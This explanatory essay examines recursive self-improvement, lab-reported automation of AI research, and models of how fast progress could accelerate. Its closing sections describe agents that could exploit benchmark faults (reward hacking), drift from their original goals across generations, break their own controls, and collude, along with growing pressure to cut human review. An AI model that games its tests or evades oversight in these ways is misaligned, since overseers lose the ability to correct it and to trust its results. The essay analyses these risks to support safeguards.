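According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis said in May that all the leading laboratories were focused on recursive self-improvement and that it would bring clear gains in research speed. He called the current stage "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. Genewein and colleagues think that systems less capable than AGI could speed up the search for a new approach if the present one proves insufficient.

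A language model that retains nothing between sessions might still discover a method for continual learning. A laboratory keeps most of its knowledge in papers, code and records of experiments, and a new copy of the model can read them. The laboratory as a whole can therefore learn even if its agents' weights stay fixed.

A more serious objection is that AI speeds up only the work it can do. If it triples the pace of half the work in the example and leaves the other half unchanged, the search takes seven years instead of four. Sutskever thinks the field is short of ideas, and if so, faster coding helps little.

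### The four routes

Genewein, in his November essay for the DeepMind Institute, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The longer report from June sets them out with their main uncertainties:

| Route | How it could lead beyond human level | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, more data and larger models | How much new ability each increase brings |
| New paradigms | A different architecture or way of training | Breakthroughs are nearly impossible to forecast |
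| Coordination of agents | Many AGIs work together as an organisation | Nobody understands well how group abilities emerge |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Progress could explode, fade or do anything in between |

Scaling could lead to superintelligence without making any single system smarter, if a company ran billions of fast copies of a human-level one. Genewein and colleagues think the central question for this route may be whether scaling can continue long enough. Even without growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload about fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But more advanced models may need much more computing power, which would offset part of the saving.

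For the second route, the report distinguishes evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. It counts continual learning as an evolution, because large teams are already working on it with the biggest models. Its examples of paradigm shifts include new kinds of hardware, and also training that relies on explicit world models, so LeCun's programme might well be one.

Coordination could work better for AIs than for people. Large organisations need layers of management because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills, and it is unclear whether copies of one model with different prompts can gain as much from working together. Mediafax mentions other risks described in Genewein's essay, including false information spreading through a group and agents colluding.

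The routes reinforce one another. More chips let a company run more research agents, and better coordination lets those agents work together as a laboratory would. If they find a more efficient training method, the same chips can support still more agents. A company can also move effort from one route to another, and Genewein and colleagues expect developers to search harder for new paradigms if scaling reaches its limits.

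A shortage of electricity or a political decision to slow down could hold back all four routes at once, so treating them as independent would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. If each had a 30% chance of success, for example, assuming independence would give a combined chance of 76%. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, from Faster, Please!, quotes the report's conclusion that superintelligence within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

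### What an AI can improve

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement (RSI) into three kinds, named after forms of human evolution. In genetic RSI, AI systems improve the code, network designs and chips that developers use to build the next systems. This is what most people mean by RSI.

In memetic recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system improves through reusable results such as tools, proofs and written reasoning. AlphaZero improved this way without changing its design. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, the network was trained to choose those moves, and the next search started from the improved network. A language model can similarly use a lot of computing power to produce good answers, which then become training data for its successor.

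In cooperative recursive self-improvement (RSI), specialisation saves resources, which the group uses to grow and specialise further. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with every physics book available. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialising, so cooperative RSI may matter little.

Weak forms of the loop already exist. AI systems help write research code and design chips, and AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. Whether each improvement makes the next come sooner is therefore more important than whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

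### When progress speeds up by itself

Economists and AI researchers have a simple model for this. Let R be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, and let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work the same chips can do. Both start at 1, and each doubling of R brings r doublings of S:

S = R^r

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. In each round of the example below, they double cumulative research effort. Each round therefore takes twice as much work as the one before, but 2^r times as many researchers do it:

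length of the next round / length of this round = 2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is greater than 1, the rounds get shorter and progress speeds up by itself. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is less than 1, it slows. The table assumes that the first round takes 12 months and that the number of researchers changes only between rounds.

| Round | Length if r = 1.2 | Efficiency afterwards | Length if r = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards |
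|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 2.3 | 12.0 months | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10.4 months | 5.3 | 14.8 months | 2.6 |
| 3 | 9.1 months | 12.1 | 18.2 months | 4.3 |

With r = 1.2, the rounds shorten fast enough that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. The popular term "the Singularity" comes from this kind of mathematical singularity. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems usually run into limits long before that, which produces an S-shaped curve. With r = 0.7, progress slows down, but efficiency still more than quadruples in under four years.

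Nobody knows the true value of r. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. That would make r 1.6 if cumulative research effort doubled once a year, or 0.8 if it doubled twice. The estimate of r therefore depends on how one measures effort, and it is not obvious whether to count researchers, their salaries or the computing power for their experiments.

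### Experiments and other limits

The model's most important omission is the computing power that experiments need. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for chips to test them. A slightly better model lets research effort depend on both the number of researchers, L, and the computing power available for experiments, C:

effort = L^a × C^(1 − a)

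Here, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much extra researchers help when C stays the same. Doubling the researchers now multiplies effort by only 2^a, so progress speeds up by itself only if a × r is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, a must be above 0.83. If a is 0.6, a × r is 0.72, and the rounds get longer almost as quickly as in the r = 0.7 column.

Better researchers could ease the shortage by choosing more promising experiments, and better algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs. But some effects appear only in large models, so the most important experiments may keep getting larger. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck of this kind for the next year.

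The model also leaves out growth in hardware, which works in the other direction. As long as the stock of chips keeps growing exponentially, even r = 0.7 eventually leads to steady exponential progress. But AI researchers can't speed up the construction of a chip factory as easily as they can speed up programming.

Finally, the formula describes software efficiency, meaning how little compute a company needs to reach a known level of performance. It has no term for discovering new abilities, such as continual learning or a new way to form concepts. A company could have r well above 1 for years and become extremely efficient at running systems that still lack these abilities.

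### How much research AI does now

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company writes in *Research acceleration* that "people still set our research priorities". Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

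This definition has the intern work "under human direction", so the amount of help it needs matters as much as the length of the task. An intern that needed several days of supervision to do several days of work would speed up research very little. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

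A simple calculation shows why the two findings are compatible. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

For f = 0.26, this is 1.35, so research would go at most 35% faster. The pace would double only at f = 0.5. Sarma and colleagues give a similar threshold as a warning sign, writing that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. The calculation is rough because it treats a share of tasks as a share of time. It also leaves out the extra experiments that a company runs only because agents have made them cheap.

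Google DeepMind has made the strongest recent claim and published the least evidence for it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of the company in August, told the Financial Times in November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (reported in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not say how large the effect was, and his remark could refer to anything from better coding tools to agents that design whole training runs.

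Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that no AI has developed a successor fully autonomously. Neither finding rules out rapid change. Anthropic's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and the formula above gives much larger gains as automation approaches 100%. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold.

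Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and think the companies are best placed to track it. But each company may hesitate to publish its numbers for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that industry agreements or the government could set common measures.

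### The July test

One of the few independent tests, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), gave agents open questions instead of tasks with a known answer. The questions came from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not have memorised the results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both pieces of research. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

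Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since July. Still, the result is consistent with METR's low opinion of model-designed AI evaluations. The agents could carry out research but did not produce results that experienced researchers accepted.

Outlook India reports that an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result, and a program can verify its proof. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, with much faster progress within a year or two. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a widely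 used method for training language models on human feedback.

Some AI research is almost as easy to check as a proof. For example, software can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss with the same data and computing power. It is much harder to check whether a new form of memory would be useful over a year of work, or whether a surprising result deserves follow-up. Automation will therefore probably speed up work on existing methods first and the search for missing components later. Early results would then favour the sufficiency view, even if the component view is right.

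### An engineering target, or a nearer one

An automated researcher is a much better engineering target than superintelligence. OpenAI has set a date for building one, and it can measure the length of the tasks its agents complete and how much help they need. The mechanism, language-model agents, already partly works, and the research intern was an intermediate test.

The specification is still vague, however. "AI researcher" could mean a system that runs experiments well or one that recognises which experiments are worth doing, and the agents in the July test did only the first. A stricter test could give human teams and AI agents the same unpublished questions and the same computing power, then ask independent experts to choose the better result without knowing who produced it. If the experts chose the agents' work half the time, the agents would be as good as the human teams on those questions.

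A company with an automated researcher could produce far more research, but it still wouldn't know how much research superintelligence requires, so superintelligence would still not be an engineering target. With r = 0.7 and a difficult missing idea, it might take decades. For now, the indirect plan is to pursue a nearer goal and rely on a forecast that superintelligence will follow.

Automated AI research may be able to reach superintelligence without a specification of it, if each generation of systems helps build a better one. The chip industry improved computing power per dollar for six decades in this way. Each generation of computers helped engineers design the next, and nobody in the 1960s needed a specification of today's chips. But chip designers always had clear measures of progress, such as the number of transistors and the cost of a calculation. General intelligence has no such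 measure above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

### When machines choose the research steps

The evaluation problem gets worse as research speeds up, because more proposals mean more false discoveries. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 really help. The test detects 80% of the useful changes but also passes 5% of the useless ones. The agents accept 16 real improvements and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of the changes they accept do not help.

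Repeating the test on those 65 changes leaves about 13 real improvements and two or three false ones. With enough computing power, the agents can therefore correct for chance results. Repetition doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing. A change that teaches the model to exploit a fault in the benchmark will pass every time, and the agents will then use that change to train the next model.

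Automating AI research makes reward hacking more dangerous, because an agent that chooses the research steps may also choose the data, the tests and the definition of an improvement. Even if people write a sensible specification for the first generation, systems several generations later could be optimizing for something else.

In theory, a program could avoid this by changing itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine. But Genewein and colleagues explain that the machine requires complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. They also mention formal verification of critical software, which could stop an agent from breaking its own controls by accident. Verification works only for properties that can be stated exactly, so it can't establish that an agent shares human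 values. Another proposal is Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a weaker, trusted system helps train a stronger one by breaking a hard task into parts it can handle. This assumes that the important judgments can be divided into smaller ones.

Mathur reports that Google intends to keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. But people may soon be the slowest part of it. If human review takes 10% of research time today and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most ten times faster. A company that wants to go faster than that must shorten the review, hand it to another model or drop it.

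People could use tests that the agents didn't choose and can't access to decide whether each new generation may take over the research, without having to approve every experiment. If every round in the earlier example produced a new generation, a two-week review would take up about 5% of a nine-month round but a third of a six-week round, so the pressure to skip it would grow as progress sped up.
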